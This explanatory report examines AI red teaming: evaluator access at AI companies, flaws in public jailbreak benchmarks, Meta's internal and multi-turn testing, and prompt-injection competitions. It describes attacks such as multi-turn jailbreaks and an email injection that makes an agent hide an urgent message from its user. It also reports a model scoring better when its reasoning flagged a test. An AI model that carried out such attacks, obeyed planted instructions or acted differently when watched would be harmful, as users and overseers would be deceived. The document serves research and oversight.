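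Anthropic gives six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to the Ukrainian article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Their access roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance.

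| | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models and selected internal tests | Roughly that of the company's own risk teams |
| Talking to staff | Pre-approved employees; others only after involving OpenAI | – | Company encourages staff to talk as they would to colleagues |
| What the company can remove | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information; results on internal-only models | Preset categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture |
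| What evaluators can say about redactions | How they affect the conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected the conclusions | Whether they were justified |

A dash means that the announced terms leave the point open.

On paper, Anthropic's terms are more generous in nearly every row. The instruction to staff may matter most, because Anthropic has asked its employees to talk to METR, while an OpenAI employee who wants to talk to Apollo may first have to find out whether they are on a list. METR can also say outright that a redaction was unjustified, which gives Anthropic a reason to redact sparingly.

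In November, METR published its first major report after the announcement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic still redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

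For this report, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the preset categories it had announced three weeks earlier would give it. METR may have worked under different terms, or the categories may be broader in practice than they sound. METR used its right to disclose the problem and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to remove.

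The exercise seems to have had some value, even though readers still had to take the main evidence on trust. They had to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement if METR is competent and independent. The report also drew public attention to a risk that Anthropic could easily have described in gentler terms. But other researchers could not check METR's reasoning step by step, and METR wrote that both its own staff and Anthropic's were quite unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. Outside experts might have helped interpret it if they had been able to see it.

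Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the way regulators station resident examiners inside the largest banks. METR has similar daily access, but only because Anthropic agreed to give it, whereas a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiner. Experts quoted by Reuters raised a similar concern about independence, since Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them.

### The dispute over Apollo's scope

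In a post on September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The November terms soon led to a dispute over whether OpenAI had kept that promise. Transluce said its own access was not comparable. Korbak called the September post an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to walk back quietly.

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurances and was first author of its earlier paper on external red teaming, defended the programme. She wrote that assessors were getting "deep access" to some of the company's most sensitive research tools and models, chosen for their importance to particular safety claims. OpenAI told NPR that embedded assessments had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

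Mowshowitz takes a middle position that seems about right. OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners and gave them valuable questions to investigate, and the programme plausibly meets its pledge under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. That agreement calls for companies to work with independent auditors or evaluators, a much weaker commitment than Altman's.

In early December, Apollo complained that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot so much that the assessors might be unable to tell whether OpenAI's models could act against users, or whether the safeguards would detect it, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Alex Meinke, who leads Apollo's research, complained that OpenAI took the pilot to be about "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale also thought the limits could prevent a definitive finding.

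The article includes OpenAI's description of the pilot but no direct reply to Meinke. OpenAI said Apollo would get models, training records, monitoring information, staff support and computing resources. Its November announcement had offered a similar list for the first stage of the work, but referred to "selected" models.

OpenAI's list and Meinke's complaint could both be accurate. The list describes the kinds of material Apollo can see, while Meinke was talking about how much of the company's work that material covers. An assessor could have every record from one part of one model's training and still know little about the other parts or other models. EconoTimes is a thin source for a dispute of this importance, and OpenAI may have explained its position elsewhere.

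Apollo could at least complain in public while the pilot was still running. An employee who thought the company had defined a test too narrowly would take a larger risk by telling a reporter, and under most confidentiality agreements probably couldn't give the details. Apollo was free to object because it had negotiated a clause that allowed it to, and because it had other work. An organisation that depended on OpenAI for most of its income might have kept quiet even with the same clause.

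### Account bans and safe harbour

Researchers who test a model without any agreement face a different sanction. One participant in the interview study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues said that OpenAI had banned a laboratory from its programming interface (API) while the laboratory was doing red-teaming work. This is one person's account, not evidence of how often such bans happen.

A ban need not mean that anyone at OpenAI objected to the research. Companies use automated systems to detect misuse of their models, and a laboratory that sends 500 requests for help with crimes looks much like a criminal who does the same. A company that never closed such accounts would be failing to enforce its own rules. But a ban in the middle of a study can ruin a comparison between models, and it may stop unrelated projects that use the same account. After one such ban, a supervisor might tell the next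 student to attack a downloadable model instead, because no company can switch it off.

Terms of service add to the worry because they commonly forbid customers to bypass a model's safeguards, which many red-teaming attacks are designed to do. A company could in principle sue a researcher who does this, but it is much more likely to close the account because that is far cheaper.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise researchers a legal and a technical safe harbour. The legal safe harbour would commit companies not to sue researchers who test a system in good faith and follow set rules, such as reporting a dangerous flaw to the company before publishing it. The technical safe harbour would protect the same researchers from losing their accounts. Several hundred people signed an open letter supporting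 the proposal.

The technical promise is harder to design, because a company cannot exempt everyone who claims to be a researcher when criminals would make the same claim. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let trusted institutions, such as universities, vouch for researchers in advance. Another possibility was an appeals process, in which researchers whose accounts a company had closed could show that they were acting in good faith. Vouching would prevent interruptions to research but favour people at well-known universities. An appeals process would be open to more people, but a researcher might lose weeks waiting for an answer.

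By early 2024, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta had adopted part of the proposal by offering some legal protection through their programmes for reporting security flaws. These programmes were designed mainly for conventional hacking, such as stealing another customer's data, and often did not clearly cover tests of whether a model writes harmful text. OpenAI went further than most by also protecting some academic research on model safety. Longpre and colleagues also objected that some companies kept the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which makes the protection least dependable when the findings are embarrassing. None of the companies they examined offered full protection against account bans. These policies may have changed since.

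A wider safe harbour would help academics and independent testers much more than industry red-teamers, because a company that promises not to ban outside researchers has not released its own employees from their NDAs. The safe harbour could help an employee who tests a competitor's model at home and wants to discuss the results, provided their own employer doesn't object. To allow interviews about work inside the company, an employer would have to make a separate promise to its staff, perhaps a short list of subjects they can discuss with researchers without asking permission.

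## How public tests differ from the tests used in industry

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people, all of whom had built red-teaming datasets or used them in research. Their study is therefore fairly good evidence about public tests, especially popular ones, but weak evidence about industry, because most of the participants were academics.

### Conversations, experts and users

Nineteen of the 22 participants worked on single-turn attacks. The number may be slightly lower, because one of the 19 said his group had also written a paper on multi-turn attacks. Several participants knew what single-turn tests miss. One explained that a model may refuse a direct request for bomb-making instructions but supply them at the end of a conversation that hides the purpose. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite a study in which some models were 71 percent more vulnerable after a five-turn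 exchange in English.

None of the 22 participants had worked on red teaming with experts outside computer science, though a few had worked with such experts on other projects, such as drug discovery with biologists. One participant said that judging a model's instructions for making poison gas requires a professional. A chemist could tell a working recipe from nonsense, while a computer scientist might count both as successful attacks.

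Participants mostly judged risks to people in general, and few considered who would use the system or whether a reply would be worse for a child or an older person. Advice on fasting for three days might be acceptable for a healthy adult but dangerous for a 14-year-old with an eating disorder, and a dataset with one label per prompt can't distinguish the two cases. One participant did start with the application, and chose different data if, for example, an insurance company would use the model to talk to customers.

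An English-only test can also miss careless advice that a model gives in another language. When one participant asked a model whether using a phone for long periods would harm their eyesight, the English reply was harsh and sarcastic, while the Chinese reply dismissed the worry and encouraged them to carry on.

### How one dataset's choices spread

Ten of the 22 participants reused existing datasets, which often meant accepting the original compilers' definition of harm. One used harmful instructions from AdvBench to build a new kind of attack. Some participants whom the study classes as having created their own data also borrowed existing material. One drew on AdvBench, and another used questions from BeaverTails, a dataset with 14 categories of harm. More than ten participants therefore worked with inherited definitions.

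Definitions of harm also spread through software. One participant used OpenAI's moderation tool to find hostile prompts in a collection of conversations, then kept those whose replies a second classifier, Llama Guard, marked as harmful. A company's idea of harm can therefore shape an academic dataset without any contact between the company and the researcher. Participants rarely questioned the definitions they had inherited, though one removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because he disagreed with how its compilers had labelled them.

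Such choices can affect a lot of later research. AdvBench has 520 prompts, and Golchin and Wetter (2026) found in *Intent Laundering* that more than 5,700 papers had cited AdvBench, HarmBench or one of four of the main datasets derived from them. Many of those papers probably cite the datasets without using them, but AdvBench's influence is still large for its size.

Many of AdvBench's 520 prompts are also near-duplicates. Golchin and Wetter scored the similarity of every pair of prompts and found that more than 45 percent of the prompts had a near-identical partner, scoring at least 0.95, and more than 11 percent had an almost exact copy, at 0.99. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11 percent of the prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94 percent of an equally large sample from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. HarmBench was much more varied than AdvBench, with 16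 percent of its prompts duplicated at 0.85.

Mathematics problems may naturally vary more than requests for help with crimes, so the comparison with GSM8K could exaggerate the problem. Golchin and Wetter work for Labelbox, a data vendor that may benefit if people think free datasets are poor. But in the interview study, one participant also said that many AdvBench prompts differed only superficially, and another said that most of the harmful actions in BeaverTails were rewordings of one another.

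Duplicate prompts distort an attack success rate, as a deliberately extreme hypothetical example shows. Suppose a dataset has 100 prompts. Of these, 45 ask how to hack a government database in slightly different words, and the other 55 ask for different things. A model complies with 11 of the 55.

| | Rate over all 100 prompts | Rate over the 56 different requests |
|---|---|---|
| Model refuses every hacking prompt | 11% | 20% |
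| Model complies with every hacking prompt | 56% | 21% |

The model handles only one request differently between the two rows, but the usual score rises from 11 to 56 percent. The duplicates make the model look safer than it is in the top row and much less safe than it is in the bottom row. AdvBench's duplicates fall into several groups, so they would usually distort the score less.

Duplicate prompts also make a result look more certain than it is. If a model refuses 100 different requests, its true failure rate is probably below about 3 percent. If the 100 prompts contain only 56 different requests, that limit rises to about 5 percent.

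Researchers still combine old datasets. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes a testing system that loads sixteen of them, with about 7,000 harmful prompts. Combining datasets should broaden the test if they are independent, but if several reuse prompts from AdvBench, the system would test some requests many times.

### When attack success rates can be compared

*Securing the AI Agent* treats attack success rates as comparable across models, but Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft argue that they often are not. They say a sound comparison requires both rates to estimate the same kind of quantity and each to measure it accurately.

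One of their examples is a paper by Huang and colleagues, which reported that a new jailbreak succeeded on 89 percent of prompts and an older one on 31 percent. For the older method, they generated one reply to each prompt. For the new one, they generated 392 replies to each prompt, 8 under each of 49 settings, and scored the one that looked most harmful. Even if each reply had only a 1 percent chance of being harmful, 392 tries would produce at least one success about 98 percent of the time. The new method may be better, but we can't tell from these two rates because it had many more tries at each prompt.

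Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 plain prompts, without any jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older Meta model. They sent each prompt 50 times, at a setting that makes replies more random. At least one reply counted as a success for 83 percent of the prompts. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks on the same model, the best scored 88 percent and most of the others scored below 60 percent. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, anyone who proposes a jailbreak and allows it 50 tries should first check that it works better than sending the plain prompt 50 times.

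Some of those 160 prompts labelled harmful were harmless. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten were about political activities, and Chouldechova and colleagues thought that answering one of these would clearly break OpenAI's rules, seven were borderline, and two were plainly acceptable to answer. A model that answers the harmless prompts gets a worse safety score than one that refuses them.

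A judge can also make two equally safe models look different. Suppose two models each give 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies, and the judge labels 80 of each model's 100 replies correctly. For model A, it labels 38 of the harmful replies and 8 of the harmless ones as harmful, for a measured success rate of 46 percent. For model B, it labels 45 and 15 as harmful, for a rate of 60 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and each type of attack.

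Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026, covers the model behind the Meta AI assistant and also gives results for other companies' models. Meta tested several models twice on the same 600 requests for help with cyberattacks, without any jailbreak. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 complied with 5.8 percent of the requests in one test and 0.8 percent in the other, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 complied with 18.2 and 21.0 percent respectively. Meta attributes the differences mainly to using different judges. They were large enough that GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro swapped places in the ranking.

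These problems matter most when someone uses the rates to choose between models or to claim that a fix has worked. Other researchers can sometimes correct a bad comparison, but only if the testers kept detailed records. The system in *Securing the AI Agent* saves each prompt, reply and verdict, so its users could at least recheck them.

### What practitioners say they need

*Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* reports interviews with 12 practitioners, 11 of whom raised problems of validity, meaning that a public test might not measure what its users think it measures. They had found datasets with wrong labels, tools with inaccurate results, and tests that defined the same harm in different ways.

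Eleven also said that public tests were not specific enough. Some datasets were too general for a customer-service chatbot. Others labelled a text as "hate speech" without recording which group it attacked. A bank that wants to know whether its chatbot insults recent immigrants would learn little from that label.

These high counts may partly reflect how the interviewers asked. They had a list of seven possible problems, including validity and specificity, and asked about any that a participant had not mentioned. But participants complained mainly about validity and specificity, though they could equally have agreed with the other five, such as a test's inability to handle a growing workload.

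Developers rarely disclose all their training data, so six of the 12 worried that a model might do well on a public benchmark because it had already seen the questions. This worry was not on the list. Some practitioners who found a suitable public benchmark used it only as inspiration for an internal one they wrote from scratch.

Meta's report suggests that this worry was still reasonable in 2026. When Meta tested models on old machine-learning competitions, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes seemed to recall the winning solutions. That test measures skill, not safety, but a model might similarly learn to refuse the exact prompts in AdvBench and still answer new requests for the same information.

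Practitioners also built internal tests for reasons that had little to do with the quality of public ones, so a better public dataset would not persuade all of them to use it. Three mentioned licensing or security, two needed to follow company policies, and two lacked the time to search for public tests. One mentioned pressure to develop new tests so that the company could claim to have something its competitors lacked.

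A company may adapt a public test, as Meta did with StrongREJECT, a dataset that draws partly on AdvBench. Meta's staff kept only the 161 prompts that asked for something seriously harmful that a criminal would have reason to want and a model could make easier to get. They then worked with experienced red-teamers to add 41 prompts, checking that none was too similar to an existing one. The additions increased the number of harm areas from six to ten.

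Meta also checked StrongREJECT's automatic judge by hand and found that up to 30 percent of the replies with the highest harm scores had been scored too high, in some cases because they never answered the question. The company added another judge to review these cases. These changes address the complaints about validity fairly directly, but Meta describes the new version as an internal benchmark, so academics who download StrongREJECT may still be using the old prompts and judge.

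### Public and internal tests on the same model

Companies rarely publish a model's results on public and internal tests side by side. Meta did so for Muse Spark when it studied whether the model could tell that it was being tested. Meta used a language model to flag any suggestion in Muse Spark's written reasoning that a scenario might be a test of its behaviour.

The report's summary says this happened in 19.8 percent of samples from public benchmarks and 2.0 percent of samples from internal tests. The section describing the work gives 17.6 and 1.0 percent, which fit its table of results much better. These numbers are averages across tests of very different sizes. If each sample counts equally, the rates are about 9.9 and 1.2 percent.

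The gap is large by any of these methods, but much of it comes from two versions of DeceptionBench, a public test of whether a model will deceive people. Muse Spark's reasoning mentioned a possible test in about 36 percent of those samples. Without those two versions, the average for public benchmarks falls to 8.6 percent. Meta's internal tests covered different subjects, such as vague requests and flattery. An instruction to lie looks more like a test than a vague question does, whether or not the benchmark is public.

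Meta offers two explanations for the gap. Muse Spark's training data may have included public discussions of the benchmarks, or the internal scenarios may have seemed more realistic. Meta could distinguish between these explanations by writing new deception scenarios in the style of DeceptionBench and keeping them private. If Muse Spark's reasoning mentioned a test as often in the new scenarios as in DeceptionBench, familiarity with the benchmark would not be the main cause.

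On three of the tests, all public, Muse Spark did clearly better in the samples where its reasoning mentioned a test. One was AbstentionBench, which includes questions that lack the information needed to answer them. Muse Spark correctly declined to answer in 82 percent of the samples where it mentioned a test and 57 percent of the others. Only 8.5 percent of samples mentioned a test, so even if awareness caused the whole difference, it would have raised the overall score by about 2 percentage points. Muse Spark may also have recognised a test without saying so in its reasoning, which would make the true effect larger.

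#### Requests for help with cyberattacks

Meta's cybersecurity tests are closer to red teaming. No model complied more than 0.4 percent of the time on 501 public prompts that asked for malicious commands, but compliance on Meta's 600 private prompts ranged from 1.5 percent for Muse Spark to 18.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. An outsider with only the public prompts would have found no meaningful difference between the models.

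The public prompts covered a narrower subject than the private ones, and Meta counted only the most malicious replies to them as failures. The private prompts follow Meta's own content policy, which its competitors did not train their models to obey, and Meta tested those models through business accounts that may have looser filters. The private test is therefore weak evidence that Muse Spark is safer than Claude, but better evidence that the public prompts have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between current models.

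#### Longer attacks and real products

Meta's improved version of StrongREJECT also shows what single-turn tests can miss. Meta attacked each model in five stages, carrying forward only the requests that had not yet succeeded. It started with plain requests, then used 23 publicly known attack templates, followed by simple and more elaborate strategies from human red-teamers. In the last stage, another language model held conversations of up to five turns and adapted its attack to the replies.

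Muse Spark resisted the elaborate single-turn attacks better than Claude Opus 4.6 did, so a single-turn test would have favoured it. After the multi-turn stage, however, the attackers' total success rate was 44.6 percent against Muse Spark and 31.7 percent against Claude.

The Meta AI assistant did worse still, even though it runs on Muse Spark and has extra filters. Meta traced this mainly to the standing instructions it gives the assistant, which made the model more willing to help with many kinds of requests. Multi-turn attacks raised the total success rate to 63 percent, and Meta reduced this to 52 percent by rewriting the instructions before launch. An academic who tested the model without those instructions would have missed the problem.

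Company testing can also continue after a fix. Meta hired the firm HandshakeAI, whose human red-teamers spent about 149 hours on several versions of the model and the assistant. Nine of their 58 attempts against the assistant succeeded. After Meta improved the assistant, the testers rewrote 34 lines of attack that had worked on earlier versions, adapting to the new defences, and two succeeded. With a fixed dataset, Meta could have learned only that the old wording no longer worked.

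### Competitions with company support

Public competitions bring academic and industry red-teaming closer together. The security firm Gray Swan runs the largest, with money and models from leading AI companies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition that Gray Swan held with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people tried about 1.8 million times to make AI agents break their rules, and over 62,000 attempts succeeded. The 22 models included several unreleased ones, and participants could attack over several turns.

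*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later public test. Participants placed prompt injections in material such as an e-mail or a code file. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, keep the user from noticing. In one scenario, an injection in a marketing e-mail made the agent mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

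This competition had 464 participants, 13 models and 41 scenarios. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes co-wrote the paper, and companies helped design the scenarios. Some coding scenarios used conversations adapted from real sessions. Academics working alone would struggle to assemble all this. The results are more realistic than those from a list of 520 bare requests.

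Competitions also attract people who were missing from the datasets in the interview study. The most successful entrant in Gray Swan's original arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacks on agents now require more technical skill, so fewer people are able and willing to take part. The firm has added challenges to help beginners learn.

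New rounds keep the attacks up to date. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists six rounds of the prompt-injection competition between late 2025 and August 2026. In October, Gray Swan began another with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection.

#### Who receives the attacks

Gray Swan doesn't share the results equally. Dziemian and colleagues describe three levels of access to the 8,648 successful attacks from their competition.

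| Recipient | What they receive |
|---|---|
| The public | 95 attacks, plus the test software without the other attacks |
| Participating companies | Attacks on their own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download |
| The UK and American government institutes | All the competition data |

The organisers published 95 of the successful attacks, or about 1 percent. They chose attacks that worked on Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, but not on any closed model. This is sensible for safety, but it excludes the attacks most useful for studying commercial products. Researchers can ask Gray Swan to run its full benchmark of 2,679 attacks for them. They get a score but not the attacks.

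#### What competition results can show

Competition data can have some of the same problems as older datasets. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, so an attack with one changed comma would count as new. A few skilled participants also disproportionately influenced the results. The organisers then limited the benchmark to nine attacks per model and scenario pair. This stops the easiest targets from dominating the benchmark, but several of the nine attacks could still be very similar.

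The success rate also depends on whether one counts all attempts or only those submitted for judging. Participants could try an attack, read the agent's reply, and then decide whether to submit the attempt. The 8,648 successes were 3.2 percent of all attempts but 12.8 percent of submissions.

Differences between competitions make it hard to measure progress from one to the next. In the 2025 competition, attacks placed in outside material succeeded 27.1 percent of the time. In the later one, the rates for individual models ran from 0.5 to 8.5 percent. Models may well have improved, but the organisers of the later competition also used different scenarios, usually required the attacks to stay hidden, and calculated the rate per attempt instead of per user session.

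Dziemian and colleagues also limited each attack to a single turn and let participants see the whole earlier conversation and the exact action they had to make the agent take. A real attacker would know much less, so the organisers treat their results as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often agents fail in practice.

Even a complete record of a public competition would not show how a company's own red team sets its priorities. Gray Swan also runs private arenas for AI companies, sometimes with models that lack safeguards. Participants sign NDAs, and Gray Swan can invite its best public competitors to join this commercial testing. People may therefore train in public competitions and later do more informative work that is confidential.

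### Other explanations for the flaws

Industry red-teamers don't help to build public tests, but several of the tests' flaws probably have other causes.

Anyone with a computer can find near-duplicate prompts, as Golchin and Wetter did. Academics also do not need a company's permission to work with a chemist, a psychologist or a lawyer, since most universities employ all three. If none of the 22 participants had worked with such experts on red teaming, academic habits and incentives are a more likely explanation than corporate secrecy.

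The evidence on single-turn testing supports the same conclusion. Anthropic released its crowd workers' conversations in 2022, before most of the 22 participants had begun to work on red teaming. Multi-turn examples from a company were therefore available to them, but 19 still concentrated on single-turn attacks.

Participants gave simpler reasons for their choices. One reused a dataset because earlier papers had used it, which made comparison fair. Two had few datasets to choose from. Others mentioned the price of API access to models and the difficulty of recruiting people to judge the replies. Professional values also mattered. One participant disliked rewriting prompts because he felt it contributed little technically. Twenty of the 22 saw red teaming as a search through a vast number of possible prompts, an approach that rewards new search methods more than careful thought about users.

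Cost alone could explain much of the preference for single-turn tests. If every message is the same length, a five-turn attack requires the model to process 15 times as much text as a single-turn attack. A single-turn test involves two messages, the prompt and the reply. In a five-turn conversation, the model has to read everything so far at each turn, so it reads 25 messages in total and writes 5. This doesn't include the cost of using another model to play the attacker. Discounts for repeated text would reduce the difference, but a student with a small budget would still notice it.

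Companies' own tests have some of the same flaws. Meta's main jailbreak test for cyberattacks used 22 fixed templates, and Meta had to repair a judge that was often wrong. Company researchers also publicly criticize these methods, as Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft did.

Industry's absence seems to better explain why public tests lack specificity. Practitioners know what customers ask, which standing instructions a product uses, and which failures cause real trouble. Academics can invent instructions for an imaginary insurance chatbot, but they have to guess whether real ones look similar. Interviewing practitioners could improve that guess. For instance, a red-teamer could briefly explain Meta's discovery that its assistant's instructions had weakened its safeguards, without revealing the instructions.

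Companies are also partly responsible for academics' limited access to models, but this is a separate problem from refusing interviews. A red-teamer who spoke freely could not give an academic a helpful-only model, a larger budget or protection from an account ban.

Researchers could test the causal claim with the list that Alvarado Garcia and colleagues compiled, which includes 39 projects from universities alone and 34 from universities working with companies. They could count how many in each group use multi-turn attacks, name an intended user or contain many near-duplicates. If the joint projects were no better, adding a company co-author would not be enough to fix public tests. But these co-authors may be research scientists who have never red-teamed a product. A stronger experiment would take a group of new dataset projects and pair half of them with an industry red-teamer for a few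 hours. Reviewers who did not know which projects had received help could then compare the finished datasets.

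## What outsiders and regulators cannot check

Most people who rely on red-teaming results did not help produce them. A hospital choosing a chatbot, or an official deciding whether to restrict a new model, may have little more than a company's summary of the results.

During the 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5, for example, Anthropic said that it had worked with government officials to test its model and had received assurances that it was safe, according to the Cato Institute (2026). This may well be true. To judge it, a reader would need to know five things:

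- **Effort:** how many attacks the testers tried, and how many people and hours this took. An afternoon's work and three months' work could both lead to the same sentence.
- **Skill:** who the testers were. Officials who find software flaws for a living would provide a much harder test than officials who draft policy.
- **Access:** which version of the model they attacked, with which safeguards, and whether they could hold long conversations with it.
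- **Criteria:** what would have counted as a serious problem, and whether the testers decided this before they began. Anthropic's chief executive called the jailbreak that Amazon found narrow, so the two companies could have agreed about what the model did and disagreed about whether it was safe.
- **Failed attempts:** what the testers tried without success. If none of the failed attacks was in Arabic, the test is poor evidence about how the model behaves in Arabic.

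The government's case against the model was no easier for outsiders to check, so they had to weigh one side's assurances against the other's. The Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, writes that officials justified the restrictions with verbal evidence and no report of an expert-led evaluation.

### What a run of failed attacks proves

Effort is the easiest of the five to express as a number. Suppose each independent attempt at an attack succeeds with probability p. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives the highest success rate consistent with n failures at 95 percent confidence, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 30 attempts, this is 9.5 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same result, 10 percent.

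| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate | Successes at that rate in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 9,500 |
| 10 | 26% | about 2,600 |
| 30 | 9.5% | about 950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 10 |

A reader who knows only that a red team found no serious problem can't tell which row applies.

These rates are upper limits, and the true rate could be zero in every row. But if the true rate were at the limit, a second round of the same length would have a 95 percent chance of at least one success. So a company that has tried an attack 30 times without success can't rule out a 95 percent chance that at least one of the next 30 people to try it will succeed.

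The calculation also assumes that the judge never misses a successful attack. If the judge recognises only half of them, 30 apparent failures are compatible with a true success rate of about 19 percent.

Real red-teamers also learn from each failure, so their attempts are not independent and the formula is only a rough guide. Thirty attempts by a skilled team that changes its approach each time could be much stronger evidence than the table suggests, and thirty rewordings of one bad idea would be much weaker evidence.

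### What companies have to report

Governments began to rely on red teaming soon after ChatGPT's release. A US executive order in October 2023 required developers to share red-team results with the government if their models posed serious risks. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The main current rules still depend heavily on tests that developers run or commission.

| Rule | What developers report | To whom | What researchers can see |
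|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A risk-management framework, a report on each model's evaluations and safeguards, and serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | Summaries, where publication is needed to assess or reduce severe risks |
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | The public | Both documents, possibly with redactions |
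| California's SB 53 | Risks from internal use, and critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Not the filings themselves |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework, and incidents within 72 hours | The public for the framework, a new state office for incidents | The framework and the office's annual reports |
| US voluntary framework | No reporting duty in the executive order, but developers can offer early access to models | Federal agencies | Government assessments, if officials choose to share them |

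The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing. The European Commission has been able to enforce these requirements since August 2026, and developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. The AI Office receives the fullest account of a company's red teaming under these rules, but it has to protect trade secrets.

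Companies that sign the code agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their models after release. An academic who qualified could run new tests but would not learn what the company's own red team had already tried.

California's SB 53, whose whistleblower protections cover some red-teamers, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. A company could probably comply without giving the number of red-teaming attempts or describing the ones that failed. If it redacts something, for instance to protect a trade secret, it must describe the kind of information removed and give a reason. Because the law focuses on catastrophes, these reports would generally not cover a chatbot's bigoted remarks or dangerous dieting advice.

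The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further on one point, by requiring developers to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

These state rules may not last in their present form. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes a bipartisan draft in Congress that would temporarily override certain state AI laws. California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits by AI evaluators, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). An audit could check a company's summary against its records, though the public would benefit only indirectly if the auditor's report stayed confidential.

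### The withheld American framework

President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created the federal scheme (Federal Register, 2026). The order told agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers can give the government access to models above a certain threshold for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order provides for nondisclosure requirements to protect developers, and lets officials share the benchmark assessments with researchers "as appropriate".

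Officials could learn a good deal this way. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that companies that take part may face more probing questions about their red-teaming results. It adds that earlier agreements, under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave a federal standards agency access to major new models, did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

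The White House said it had completed the framework by August 1 but did not publish it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for its release a month later (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government soon handed over 132 pages, but the AI critic Gary Marcus said they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

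In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had explained the refusal in a letter to the nonprofit.

The most detailed account of that letter is *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), published by Bot Mutiny, a little-known website. The government withheld all 60 pages it had found. The framework takes up seven pages, a draft executive order takes up another seven, and the other 46 are correspondence telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model. Officials argued that unauthorised disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security."

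Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, since models could learn published benchmark questions in training. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but added, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works" (The Daily Signal, 2026, *SCOOP*). A group of AI policy advocates asked for the framework's release but accepted that officials might legitimately withhold parts of it (ARI, 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*).

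Chilson's conclusion may be slightly too strong, because the seven pages could contain thresholds or procedures that would help an attacker. Outsiders can't tell without reading them. They also can't tell whether the government asks companies for failed attempts or just accepts their conclusions. So if a company announces that its model has been through the federal process, the public has little idea how demanding it was.

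### Who sets the terms at public events

Public red-teaming events let outsiders test models themselves. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) examines such events through 26 interviews and direct observation of three events. It was a collaboration between the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance.

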